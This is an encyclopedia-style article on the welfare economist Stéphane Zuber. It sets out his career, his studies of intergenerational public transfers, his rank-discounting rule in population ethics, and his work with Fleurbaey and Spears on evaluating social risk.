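# Stéphane Zuber: career and work in welfare economics

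## Zuber's training, posts and collaborators

Stéphane Zuber (born 1980) is a French welfare economist. Welfare economics studies when one state of society is better than another, and Zuber mostly works on cases where the people affected belong to different generations. He is a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, directs the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne in Paris, and is an associate professor at the Paris School of Economics. The school's introduction to his episode of the podcast *Economics for everybody* describes his field as fairness between generations and long-term decisions, with a particular interest in climate policy.

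Zuber asks what rule should rank policies that can change the population, which an ordinary cost-benefit calculation takes as given. A limit on carbon emissions, for example, changes how well people will live in 2150, how many there will be, which people they are, and the chance that there is anyone at all. In a seminar abstract, *Fair intergenerational decision making*, he objects that most climate analyses add up expected well-being, give less weight to later dates, and ignore the question of how to measure well-being when people want different things and their wants change. His best-known proposal is rank-discounting, a rule that gives people less weight the better off they are relative to others. He has also worked on risks that fall on a whole society, chiefly with Marc Fleurbaey and Dean Spears, and on climate policy when extinction is possible.

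### The career

According to his *CV S. Zuber* (2025), Zuber studied from 2001 to 2006 at the École normale supérieure in Paris, a small and very selective school that trains many French academics. In 2003 he took a degree in philosophy at the Sorbonne and a master's-level diploma in economics, and then spent a year as a visiting student in the demography department at Berkeley. He received his doctorate in economics from Toulouse in 2007. From 2008 to 2011 he was a postdoctoral fellow at CORE, a research centre for economics and operations research at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium.

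The CNRS hired Zuber in 2011. He worked first in a unit at Université Paris Descartes, then moved to the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne in 2013. He also visited Princeton that year. In 2017 he obtained the habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctorates. In 2018 he was promoted to research director and received the CNRS bronze medal. The CNRS gives that medal for early research that has established someone as a specialist; Zuber (2022), in *CV S. Zuber*, describes it as the prize for the best work by a young researcher in economics.

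Centre d'Economie de la Sorbonne's staff page, *ZUBER Stéphane*, lists him as "CES Director and Research Director". The second title, *directeur de recherche* in French, is a civil-service rank and need not involve directing anything. CNRS's *Guide candidat concours chercheurs 2025* (2024) divides the organisation's researchers into two corps, *chargé de recherche* and *directeur de recherche*, and CNRS's *Guide concours chercheurs 2023* translates the higher one as "senior researcher". Directing the Centre is a management job. The director chairs an executive committee that meets at least monthly on scientific direction, staff and money. The Centre is a joint unit of Université Paris 1, the CNRS and the development-research institute IRD, and has about 100 permanent faculty members and as many doctoral students, according to Centre d'Economie de la Sorbonne's *About us*.

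Zuber's CVs disagree on two dates. The 2025 version dates the start of the directorship to 2023, while his *Curriculum Vitae*, a newer document with entries for 2026, dates it to 2024. The later date is right, because the Centre d'Economie de la Sorbonne's *Governance* puts the handover at 1 January 2024. The 2025 version dates his Paris School of Economics post to 2013, and the newer one dates it to 2023. The earlier date seems more likely, at least for some form of affiliation, because his March 2022 CV already lists a post there from 2013.

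### Who pays for whom: the studies of public transfers

Zuber's first research was in accounting rather than ethical rules. At Berkeley he joined Antoine Bommier, an economist then at Toulouse, and the Berkeley demographers Ronald Lee and Timothy Miller in a study of what each American generation pays into the welfare state and gets out of it. Such questions are usually about pensions and health care, which transfer money from the young to the old. In *The Development of Public Transfers in the US*, Bommier, Lee and colleagues (2004) also included public schooling, which the old pay for.

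For each birth year *s* they computed a net present value at birth, which is the benefits a person can expect over a lifetime minus the taxes that pay for them:

NPV(s) = ∫ e^(−rx) · [l(x, s+x) / l(0, s)] · [β(x, s+x) − τ(x, s+x)] dx

Here *x* is age, running from birth to the longest possible life. The ratio in *l* is the chance of surviving to that age, β is the average benefit received at that age and τ is the average tax paid. The first factor discounts amounts that come later in life at an interest rate *r* of 3% a year. People receive schooling about thirty years before the average age at which they pay taxes, and about sixty years before they draw old-age benefits. A dollar of schooling therefore counts for two and a half times as much as a dollar of tax and about six times as much as a dollar of pension.

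Counting education largely reverses the familiar picture of the old living at the expense of the young. For people born in 1926, Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and old-age health programmes, brought a net gain worth 6% of lifetime earnings. But that generation also paid for far more schooling than it had received, at a net cost of 4.5%, which left it only 1.5% ahead. People born between 1928 and 1942 lost at least 5% of lifetime earnings through the school system because they paid to educate the large baby-boom generation. Children born in 2004 are projected to gain 7.8% from education and lose 2.6% from the old-age programmes, for a net gain of 5.2%. In the published version, *Who Wins and Who Loses?*, Bommier, Lee and colleagues (2010) found that every generation born from 1950 to 2050 gains on balance, while many people who were old at the time of writing lose.

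The figures for recent generations are mostly forecasts, and they depend on a guess about how Congress will close the programmes' future deficits. The baseline in the 2004 draft assumes half will come from higher taxes and half from lower benefits, in which case people born after 2052 lose more and more. If Congress only cut benefits, every generation born after 1975 would gain about 2%, apparently for good. If it only raised taxes, everyone alive in 2004 would do better than under the cuts, but people born in 2090 would do worse by 12% of their lifetime earnings. Changing the interest rate mattered less, and the broad pattern held at rates from 2.2% to 5%.

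*Le développement des transferts publics d'éducation et d'assurance vieillesse par génération* (2007), a companion study of France, covers education and pensions from 1850 to 2000. Zuber, Bommier and colleagues found that people born between 1910 and 1920, who did well out of public pensions, had also paid heavily for their children's schooling. Those born in the 1990s will pay large pensions to their parents but receive schooling of similar value. The French born between 1950 and 1960 fare worst, though their losses are limited. In the American accounts, which also include health care, people born in those years gain overall.

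Bommier and his co-authors measured only flows of money, so their results don't settle whether the transfers were fair. They left out side effects, such as faster economic growth, and measures of individual welfare because they considered both too controversial. They ask whether it was legitimate to take 5% of the lifetime earnings of people born around 1935 for the sake of richer successors, but they decline to answer. An answer needs a rule for weighing one generation's loss against another's gain. Bommier and Zuber turned to such rules in 2008 with a paper on whether a preference for avoiding catastrophes can reconcile discounting the future with fairness between generations, and most of Zuber's later papers are also about them.

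### Collaborators and other duties

Zuber's closest collaborator is Marc Fleurbaey, a welfare economist at the CNRS and the Paris School of Economics who was at Princeton when Zuber visited. Fleurbaey co-wrote 18 of the 38 journal articles in Zuber's newer CV. The two work on fairness under risk, discounting and climate policy. Fleurbaey received the CNRS silver medal in 2024, according to the Paris School of Economics' *Awards PSE*.

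Geir Asheim is an economist at the University of Oslo who has long worked on fairness between generations, the subject of his Toulouse talk *Intergenerational Equity* (Asheim 2009). He and Zuber developed rank-discounting and have since studied how to rank outcomes with infinitely many people.

Dean Spears, an economist and demographer at the University of Texas at Austin, works with Zuber on the foundations of utilitarianism when both risk and population size vary. Mark Budolfson, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, has held posts at Rutgers and Austin. He led a study with Zuber, Spears and others on returning carbon-tax revenue to the public, and the three are now writing on how to count the welfare of several species at once.

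In 2014, Aurélie Méjean joined Zuber's grant-funded project on fairness under risk as a postdoctoral researcher. Antonin Pottier joined another, on climate change and population, in 2017. Both became co-authors of the climate studies.

Zuber was a co-editor of *Economics and Philosophy* from 2023 to 2025 and has sat on the editorial boards of *Social Choice and Welfare* and *Mathematical Social Sciences*. Since 2016 he has been a member of the ethics and society committee of ANDRA, the French agency for radioactive waste, whose decisions affect people many generations from now. His Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne page, *M. Stephane Zuber*, lists "economic simulation by AI" and "algorithms" among his areas of expertise. In 2024-25 he led a CNRS-funded project on using AI to understand collective decisions and behaviour.

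### The basic concepts

A **social welfare function** is a formula that ranks outcomes for a whole society from the well-being of its members. Suppose a policy can leave a society's two members at (10, 10) or (4, 18). The sums are 20 and 22, so adding up well-being ranks the unequal outcome higher. Comparing only the worse-off person, 10 against 4, ranks the equal outcome higher. So does adding up square roots, which gives about 6.32 for the equal outcome and 6.24 for the unequal one. The square root makes each extra unit count for less the more a person already has. A formula with that property is inequality-averse, meaning it ranks a smaller total above a larger one if the smaller is spread evenly enough.

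One could argue for ever about which formula looks best. Zuber's usual method is **axiomatization**, a proof that one rule, or family of rules, is the only one that satisfies a stated list of conditions. The two-person society is enough to show how this goes. Suppose a consistent ranking of outcomes has to meet three conditions:

- If one person gains and nobody loses, the outcome is better.
- Swapping which person has which level of well-being makes no difference.
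- Adding a fixed amount to one person's well-being in both of the outcomes under comparison never changes how they rank.

The outcomes (10, 10) and (4, 16) have the same sum. Adding 6 to the first person in both, which the third condition allows, gives (16, 10) and (10, 16). These differ only by a swap, so they are equally good by the second condition, and so is the original pair. By the first condition, (4, 18) is better than (4, 16), so it is also better than (10, 10). The same steps work for any two outcomes, which leaves ranking by the sum as the only possible ranking.

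Such a proof makes the disagreement clearer. Anyone who still thinks (10, 10) is better has to reject one of the conditions, most naturally the third, which makes the ranking depend only on gains and losses, regardless of how well off the person was to begin with.

**Social discounting** means giving less weight to benefits that come later. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit *t* years away is divided by 1.03 to the power *t*. A benefit a century away is divided by about 19, so saving one life today would count as much as saving 19 lives a hundred years from now. At 1%, it is divided by only 2.7. If people in 2125 will be richer, discounting money is easy to defend, even for a planner who gives everyone's well-being equal weight, because an extra 100 euros will do less for them. Discounting well-being merely because of its date is much harder to justify, since nobody chooses when to be born.

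All this assumes a fixed population. When policies change how many people exist, adding up well-being and averaging it can rank outcomes differently. **Total utilitarianism** is the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being in it, and **average utilitarianism** is the view that it is as good as the average. On a scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, suppose ten people are each at 10. Adding ten more at 4, without affecting the first ten, raises the total from 100 to 140 but lowers the average from 10 to 7. The addition is therefore an improvement under total utilitarianism and a loss under average utilitarianism.

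The average view has an awkward implication when lives are bad. If ten people are at −10, adding ten more at −8 raises the average to −9. On the average view, it is therefore better to create ten people whose lives are worth avoiding, only because the others are even worse off.

A **critical level** is the well-being at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. It is zero for total utilitarianism and the existing average for average utilitarianism, which is 10 in the first example. A third approach sets the level above zero, for instance at 5, subtracts it from each person's well-being, and adds up the results. The original ten people then score 50. Ten more people at 4 contribute −1 each and lower the score to 40, so adding them makes the outcome worse even though their lives are worth living.

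The main reason for wanting a positive critical level is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the British philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that, for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger one with lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies this, since ten billion people at 100 have a total of 1,000 billion, while 1,100 billion people at 1 have a total of 1,100 billion. Average utilitarianism avoids the conclusion because 1 is less than 100. A critical level of 5 also avoids it, because every life at 1 subtracts 4 from the score. But this critical level creates another problem. Adding ten people at 4 lowers the score by 10, while adding one person at −3 lowers it by 8, so the rule ranks creating one person who suffers above creating ten whose lives are worth living.

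## Rank-discounting and the Repugnant Conclusion

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and economist, called discounting well-being by its date "ethically indefensible". But if investment makes people steadily richer, giving every generation equal weight can require the earliest and poorest generations to make large sacrifices for successors who would be better off anyway. The economist James Mirrlees calculated that, under equal weighting, present generations should save up to half of their net income.

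### Discounting by rank

Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, a paper that the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2012, proposed discounting by rank instead of date. They line generations up from worst off to best off, whatever order they live in, and score an outcome by

W = u(x[1]) + β·u(x[2]) + β²·u(x[3]) + …

Here x[1] is the consumption of the worst-off generation, x[2] that of the next worst-off, and so on. The function *u* turns consumption into a value, and β is a number between 0 and 1.

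Suppose β is 0.9 and three successive generations consume 10, 20 and 30. Rank-discounting gives them weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the same as discounting by date. If climate damage reverses the order to 30, 20 and 10, discounting by date still gives the last generation a weight of 0.81, but rank-discounting gives it 1 and gives 0.81 to the first generation, which is now the richest.

A planner who discounts by rank therefore favours nobody for being born early. The planner gives a richer future less weight only because of inequality aversion, and discounts it more as that aversion increases. Zuber and Asheim apply this to the dispute between the economists William Nordhaus, who recommends cutting emissions gradually, and Nicholas Stern, who calls for immediate action. If future generations will be better off despite climate change, strong inequality aversion supports Nordhaus. If climate change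 will leave them worse off, the discount rate should be negative and the case for strong action is much better.

Tjalling Koopmans's classic axiomatization of discounting by date uses separability. Zuber and Asheim keep his conditions but apply them only to sequences in which consumption never falls. In their example, one might accept that (1, 4, 5, 5, 5, …) is better than (2, 2, 5, 5, 5, …), since the second-poorest generation gains 2 and the poorest loses only 1. But if all later generations consume 2, the generation that gains is the richest, and one might reasonably refuse the same trade. Full separability rules out treating the two cases differently.

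### When the number of people changes

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, extended the rule to outcomes with different populations. They rank individual people instead of generations, and the score becomes

W = β·(u(x[1]) − u(c)) + β²·(u(x[2]) − u(c)) + … + βⁿ·(u(x[n]) − u(c))

where *n* is the number of people, x[r] is the lifetime well-being of the person at rank *r*, and *c* is a critical-level parameter of zero or more. They prove that a ranking has this form if and only if it meets seven conditions.

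Three of the conditions are routine. The ranking must be complete and consistent, it must not change abruptly when well-being changes slightly, and for a fixed number of people it must treat everyone alike and count higher well-being as better. Under another condition, adding someone at well-being level *c* makes no difference as long as nobody is above *c*.

Two weaker conditions replace full separability. Adding the same person to two outcomes must leave their ranking unchanged if that person is the worst off in both. The same applies if the person is the best off in both, but only when the two outcomes have the same number of people. Asheim and Zuber leave open what happens when the added person is somewhere in the middle.

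The last condition, "egalitarian equivalence", does most to block the Repugnant Conclusion. Whenever one outcome is better than another, there must be some level of well-being such that arbitrarily large populations with everyone at that level rank between the two. Total utilitarianism violates this condition because it ranks a large enough population at any positive level above any given outcome. A contrived rule that uses average well-being for odd-numbered populations and total well-being for even-numbered ones meets the condition and still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, so the condition doesn't quite assume the desired result.

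In the proof, adding a new worst-off person moves everyone else up one rank. If adding that person to both outcomes never changes which is better, each rank's weight must be the same multiple of the one before, which is why the weights are powers of β. Egalitarian equivalence then requires β to be less than 1, so the weights have a finite sum. This settles comparisons between outcomes in which everyone is at or below *c*. To compare any other outcomes, Asheim and Zuber add enough very badly off people to both to make each as bad as a population in which everyone is equally well off at a level below *c*. The added people are the worst off in both outcomes, so adding them doesn't change the ranking.

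As β approaches 1, the weights become nearly equal and the rule approaches critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the values above the critical level without discounting. As β approaches 0, the rule approaches leximin, which ranks outcomes by their worst-off person, breaking ties by the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on.

### A worked example

Let β be 0.9, *c* be zero and u(x) = x. Ten people at 100 score 100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰), or about 586. The infinite sum 0.9 + 0.9² + … is 9, so a population at 1 scores less than 9 however large it is, and the Repugnant Conclusion fails.

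But the weights that produce this result also mean that adding a good life can lower an outcome's score. One person at 100 scores 90. Adding someone at 1 moves the first person to rank 2, and the score falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 100 = 81.9. The newcomer would need to be at 10 to leave the score at 90. The parameter *c* is zero here, but it is the actual critical level only when nobody is above it. With ten people already at 100, a newcomer would need to be at about 65, and with 44 people at 100, about 99.

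The rule also favours smaller populations. Let *s* be the consumption at which a life is neutral, and suppose there are enough resources to give 100 people *s* each. Let the value of a life with consumption *y* be 1/*s* − 1/*y*. A planner who adds up these values without discounting would create 50 people and give each 2*s*. With β at 0.9, the best number is 21, each with nearly 5*s*.

### Comparison with other rules

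A positive critical level also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, but it leads to the Very Sadistic Conclusion, named by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. This says that for any population with terrible lives, some large enough population with lives worth living would be worse. At a critical level of 5, ten people at −100 score −1,050. Each person at 1 contributes −4, so 263 of them score −1,052. Under rank-discounting with the same critical level and β at 0.9, the ten people at −100 score about −615, while people at 1 score above −36 however many there are.

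Average utilitarianism and leximin avoid both conclusions but have the opposite fault. They rank one person at 101 above ten billion people at 100, an example of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Asheim and Zuber compare the rules on nine principles, including these six:

| | Rank-discounting | Total utilitarianism | Positive critical level | Average utilitarianism | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
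| Avoids the Repugnant Conclusion | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids the same conclusion for lives just above *c* (the Weak Repugnant Conclusion) | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Adding a life below zero always makes things worse | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Avoids the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
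| Adding a life above zero never makes things worse (Mere Addition) | no | yes | no | no | no |

Of the nine principles in the table, rank-discounting fails only Mere Addition, though it meets two of the others only for suitable choices of *u*. That is a good result, but it depends on the choice of principles. None of the nine concerns whether unaffected people or copying a whole population can change a ranking.

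### The costs

Failing Mere Addition is less damaging than it looks, because anyone who cares about equality and rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to give up Mere Addition. Suppose we start with ten people at welfare level 100 and add 10,000 people at level 1. Mere Addition implies that the larger population is no worse. Its average welfare is about 1.1, so a population of 10,010 people all at 1.2 has a higher total and no inequality, and should be better. It follows that 10,010 people at 1.2 are better than ten people at 100, which is a small version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

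A more awkward problem is that rank-discounting, like a positive critical level, implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people who suffer can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. In the worked example, adding one person at −1 to the person at 100 gives a score of 80.1, while adding two people at 1 gives 74.6. Rank-discounting does limit how bad such comparisons can get, because it avoids the *Very* Sadistic Conclusion.

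Whether adding a person is good can also depend on people the addition doesn't affect. If one person is at 100, adding someone at 50 raises the score from 90 to 126. If ten people are at 100, the same addition lowers it from 586 to 573, even if the ten live on another continent and never hear of the newcomer. Asheim and Zuber accept this consequence in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2018), a chapter whose final version dates from 2022. A planner using the rule must consider far-future population policies and, to stay consistent over time, the well-being of the dead.

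Copying a population can also change how outcomes rank. When β is 0.9, the outcome (4, 18) is better than (10, 10), with a score of 18.2 against 17.1. If each person is replaced with three identical people, the order reverses, and the unequal outcome scores 41.8 against 42.2 for the equal one. Adding more copies shifts the weight towards the worst off.

Asheim and Zuber argue that this drawback is worth accepting. Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden had described two dangers. Tiny gains to enough well-off people could justify a large sacrifice by the worst off, and a small gain to the worst off could justify a sacrifice by a great many others. Given some standard conditions, no ranking that stays the same when populations are copied can rule out even the mildest forms of both. Rank-discounting can, but it still allows some extreme sacrifices if enough people rank between those who gain and those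 who lose. With β at 0.9, all the ranks above the hundredth have a combined weight of about 0.00024, so a gain of 1 for the worst-off person would outweigh a loss of 3,000 for each of a billion people at those ranks.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) study choices that affect only some people, while a large "background population" exists either way. They prove that, as the background population grows with its distribution of well-being fixed, rank-discounting comes to agree with a version of leximin whose critical level is the highest well-being in the background. In the worked example, 66 background people at well-being 100 are enough to make adding someone at 99.9 worse than adding no one. With 86 background people, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

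Tarsney and Thomas derive a "Snobbish Conclusion" from this. Adding one person with an excellent life, along with any number of people with even better lives, can make the world worse merely because enough existing people are slightly better off than that one person. This can happen even if the background average is terrible, so dislike of inequality or of a falling average doesn't explain it. They call the result crazy, and it is the most serious objection to the rule. But the theorem requires background people at levels between and above those of the people affected, so a large background alone is not enough. Anyone worse off than all of the affected people has no influence on the ranking, so a long history of short animal lives might make no difference.

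Choosing β much closer to 1 would make these effects negligible in populations of ordinary size, but it would also make the rule less effective at avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. If β is one part in ten trillion below 1, ten billion people at 100 score just under 1,000 billion, while 1,100 billion people at 1 score about 1,042 billion. The rule then ranks the vast, barely happy population higher, as total utilitarianism does. It still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in the strict sense, because no number of people at 1 can outrank a trillion people at 100, but this does little to reassure anyone troubled by the smaller case.

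### An alternative and its limits

In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2022, revised 2024), Sakamoto constructs a rule that also avoids the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion. The rule is the sum of two terms. The first is total well-being, transformed so that it cannot exceed a fixed limit, and this limit blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. The second is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* people's well-being, which drops to zero if anyone's well-being is zero or negative.

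The rule is extremely sensitive to a single life at zero. If the limit is 10, a trillion people at 100 score about 110, but adding one person at zero reduces the geometric mean to zero and leaves a score of at most 10, which is worse than a single person at 11. Sakamoto doesn't recommend the rule, and concedes that one neutral life can ruin a "galactic utopia".

Sakamoto proves that no ranking can avoid the Weak Repugnant Conclusion and also satisfy full separability, a mild preference for equality, a basic requirement that higher well-being is better, and the existence of a critical level for at least one population. Sakamoto considers two families of rules acceptable: critical-level utilitarianism, which keeps separability and accepts the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, and rank-based rules, which avoid that conclusion but give up separability. On this view, even a cleverer version of rank-discounting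 could not remove the influence of unaffected people.

### The 2021 statement

All this effort assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion is worth avoiding. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a short statement in the journal *Utilitas*, argue that it has received too much attention. The 29 authors include Asheim, Fleurbaey, Spears and Budolfson. Zuber's name comes first only because the list is in reverse alphabetical order, and Spears is the corresponding author. They agree on three claims:

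- An approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
- Other properties of an approach matter too, and may prove decisive.

The statement does not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. The authors disagree about why their three claims are true. Some think intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, or that people picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Others read the impossibility theorems as evidence for the conclusion, doubt that it would affect any real decision, or doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. They also note that Parfit, late in his career, called his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a "mistake".

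Some readers objected that the statement relied on the number and standing of its signatories rather than on new arguments, and worried that it would discourage young researchers from working on the problem. Defenders replied that joint statements on method are common in other sciences and that the first claim is a substantive position. Most of the arguments were already in print, as the critics said, but researchers in a field organised around one test may need to know that many of its leading members no longer think passing it is essential.

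In one of those arguments, Spears and Budolfson say that avoiding the original Repugnant Conclusion gains little, because even average utilitarianism implies a similar conclusion once the comparison includes people who exist either way. Sakamoto replies that this similar conclusion is not clearly repugnant, and that Spears and Budolfson's more general proof relies on conditions many acceptable rules don't meet.

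Zuber could consistently sign the statement after devising a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because it denies that avoiding the conclusion is necessary but takes no position on whether it is desirable. Asheim and Zuber had also defended rank-discounting on other grounds, such as equality and the Very Sadistic Conclusion. But the statement makes their rule harder to defend against total utilitarianism. If the statement is right, total utilitarianism can't be dismissed for implying the Repugnant Conclusion, and its rankings never depend on people who are unaffected.

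## How to judge risks that fall on a whole society

The rules discussed so far rank outcomes that are certain. Most policies have uncertain outcomes, so a planner who cares about fairness has to decide whether to judge it by people's chances or by their results. Suppose a coin toss determines how well Ann and Bob fare. In the *shared gamble*, both get a utility (a number measuring lifetime well-being) of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. In the *split gamble*, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. In both gambles, each person has an even chance of getting 1, and the expected total utility (the average weighted by probability) is 1. But the split gamble is certain to leave one of them worse off than the other.

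Zuber and Fleurbaey developed rules that can rank the shared gamble higher. Zuber also proved results with Spears and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson that lead to additive rules, under which the two gambles are equally good.

### Fairness in the final outcome

Fleurbaey proposed a way to judge fairness by results in 2010. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the **equally distributed equivalent**, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. A policy's score is the expected value of these levels:

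V = Σ p(s) · g⁻¹( [g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ)] / n )

Here p(s) is the probability of outcome *s*, *n* is the number of people in that outcome, and u₁ to uₙ are their utilities. The function *g* expresses inequality aversion, and g⁻¹ turns the average back into a level of well-being. The rule's full name is the expected equally distributed equivalent, or EEDE.

Let *g* be the square root. The shared gamble gives an equivalent of 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so it scores 0.5. In the split gamble, the average of √1 and √0 is 0.5, and squaring that gives an equivalent of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, so the shared gamble is better.

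Fleurbaey's defence is that the planner knows something Ann and Bob don't. Neither can tell who will win the split gamble, but the planner knows that one will win and the other will lose. The drawback is that the planner may overrule everyone. If the split gamble paid both people an extra 0.1 in every case, each would expect 0.6 instead of 0.5, and both would choose it. Its EEDE score would still be only 0.466, so the planner would reject it. The bonus has to reach 0.125 before the planner agrees with them.

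The result also depends on the planner's attitude to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015) showed in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism* that EEDE rules can separate risk aversion from inequality aversion, because the planner can apply a second function to the equivalents before averaging them. If that function is also the square root, the two gambles tie. If it curves more sharply, the split gamble is better, since it rules out the case where both people lose. The planner therefore favours the shared gamble only if they dislike inequality more than risk. A preference for avoiding catastrophes, the subject of Zuber's 2008 paper with Bommier, favours the split gamble.

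### Respecting people's own choices

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for adding up utilities. He assumed that each person and the planner rank gambles by expected utility, and that the planner follows people's preferences whenever they all agree. He proved that the planner must then maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which economists infer from a person's choices among gambles. Such choices show how risk-averse someone is, but not how to compare one person's units with another's.

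A common solution gives everyone a utility of 0 at the worst option and 1 at either the best option or a poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, object that this can give a very risk-averse person just below the poverty line lower priority than a less risk-averse person just above it. They instead divide each person's utility by its slope at the poverty line, so that an extra euro there counts the same for everyone.

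Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her consumption and Bob's is the logarithm of his, which makes Bob more risk-averse. At half the poverty line, an extra euro counts as 1.41 for Ann and 2 for Bob. At four times the line, it counts as 0.5 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob. Anyone below the line therefore has priority over anyone above it. Being more risk-averse raises a person's priority below the line and lowers it above the line. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that, if nobody likes risk, this is the only scaling that respects unanimous choices among gambles and never counts a transfer from someone above the line to someone below it as a loss.

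The rule doesn't favour every transfer from richer to poorer. If Ann is at five times the line and Bob at four times, taking a euro from Bob to give to Ann counts as an improvement, because her gain is worth 0.45 and his loss only 0.25. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that no rule of Harsanyi's kind can fully avoid this problem when people differ in their attitudes to risk.

The scaling limits inequality when a society shares a risk to its income. The best allocation leaves nobody below the poverty line if there is enough for everyone to reach it, and gives nobody more than that line if there isn't. Under the 0-to-1 scaling, the best allocation would give nearly everything to one person for some combinations of preferences.

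*Fair Utilitarianism* also covers changes in population. Fleurbaey and Zuber treat risk aversion as a burden, since a more risk-averse person would pay more to escape the same risk. So they require that, when everyone in a society shares a given risk equally, replacing one member with someone less risk-averse does not make the society worse off. Together with respect for unanimous choices and a critical level of consumption, this requirement leads to the same scaling, with the critical level replacing the poverty line.

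In *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025) consider policies that leave it uncertain what people will receive, whether they will exist and what they will want. They start from the fact that no ranking can meet minimal standards of fairness, rationality and respect for people's preferences among gambles. One response is to stop following those preferences and use an EEDE rule. Another is to compare people by their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities even when there is no risk, as *Fair Utilitarianism* does.

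A planner can also give up expected utility for society as a whole. The planner then replaces each person's gamble with the sure level of well-being that the person would accept instead, and judges fairness between those levels. Strangely, the planner can then rank a gamble above all of its possible results. Suppose a coin flip gives either Ann or Bob a well-being of 1 and the other 0, and each would accept a sure 0.5 instead. If the planner averages the square roots of their well-being and squares the result, the gamble scores 0.5, while each of its possible results scores 0.25.

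Insisting on expected utility can have an equally serious drawback. In *Fair management of social risk*, Zuber and Fleurbaey (2017) found that it leads to maximin if the planner must also respect preferences in a strong sense and the ranking of final outcomes doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Maximin ranks outcomes by the worst-off person alone.

### Chances of existing

EEDE, like rank-discounting, violates full separability, so its ranking of two gambles can depend on people whom neither gamble affects, including people who died centuries ago. With only Ann and Bob, the split gamble with the 0.1 bonus scored 0.466 and the shared gamble 0.5. If we add Carol, who has 1 whatever happens, the split gamble scores 0.621 and the shared gamble 0.556, so the order reverses. The shared gamble no longer guarantees equality, because Ann and Bob may both end up at 0 while Carol has 1.

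In *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) showed that the only EEDE rules that ignore the utilities of the dead are utilitarian rules and a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, which appeared in a journal in 2023, defend rules of the form

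V = Σ p(s) · ( [g(u₁) − g(c)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(c)] )

where *c* is the critical level. Such a rule can still be inequality-averse, for instance if *g* is the square root. But each person's contribution depends only on that person's own utility, so the shared and split gambles tie.

Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes that the planner follows unanimous preferences among gambles. Another argument, from the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, assumes that the existence of unaffected people makes no difference. Egalitarians reject both assumptions, so Spears and Zuber looked for a premise that doesn't directly state either. Their premise is that higher utility should go to possible people who are more likely to exist.

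Suppose one possible person has a 0.9 chance of existing and another has a 0.5 chance. If they exist, one will have a utility 10 above the critical level and the other 4 above it. If *g* leaves utilities unchanged, giving the 10 to the likelier person scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 11, and giving it to the other person scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.6. Spears and Zuber compare the second assignment to "levelling down", which means making some people worse off for the sake of equality without benefiting anyone.

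Their example of how EEDE breaks this premise has four equally likely states. A happy person with utility 2 exists in state A, a bystander with utility 1 in state B, and a less happy person, also with utility 1, in state D. The planner can add either the happy person to state B, beside the bystander, or the less happy person to state C, which is otherwise empty. The premise favours adding the happy person, but EEDE with square roots ranks that option lower, at 1.11 against 1.25, if an empty state scores zero.

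Inequality aversion explains only a small part of the result, which Spears and Zuber attribute to the inequality between the happy person and the bystander. Average utilitarianism, which has no inequality aversion, gives 1.125 and 1.25. The larger reason is that both rules average within each state. Adding the happy person to state B raises its average from 1 to 1.5, whereas adding the less happy person to state C raises its score from 0 to 1.

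The premise is also stronger than the example with 11 and 8.6 suggests. It holds every other person's chance of existing fixed but puts no condition on who exists *together*, and the proof relies on this. Spears and Zuber compare two gambles. In the first, there is a one-in-three chance that two groups and one additional person all exist together, and otherwise nobody exists. In the second, exactly one of the three exists, each with a one-in-three chance. If either gamble were better, they could shift a tiny probability from the additional person to someone slightly happier or less happy and contradict the premise. The gambles must therefore be equally good, so the value of a combined population is the sum of the values of its parts. Anyone who cares how people fare relative to one another will object at this point.

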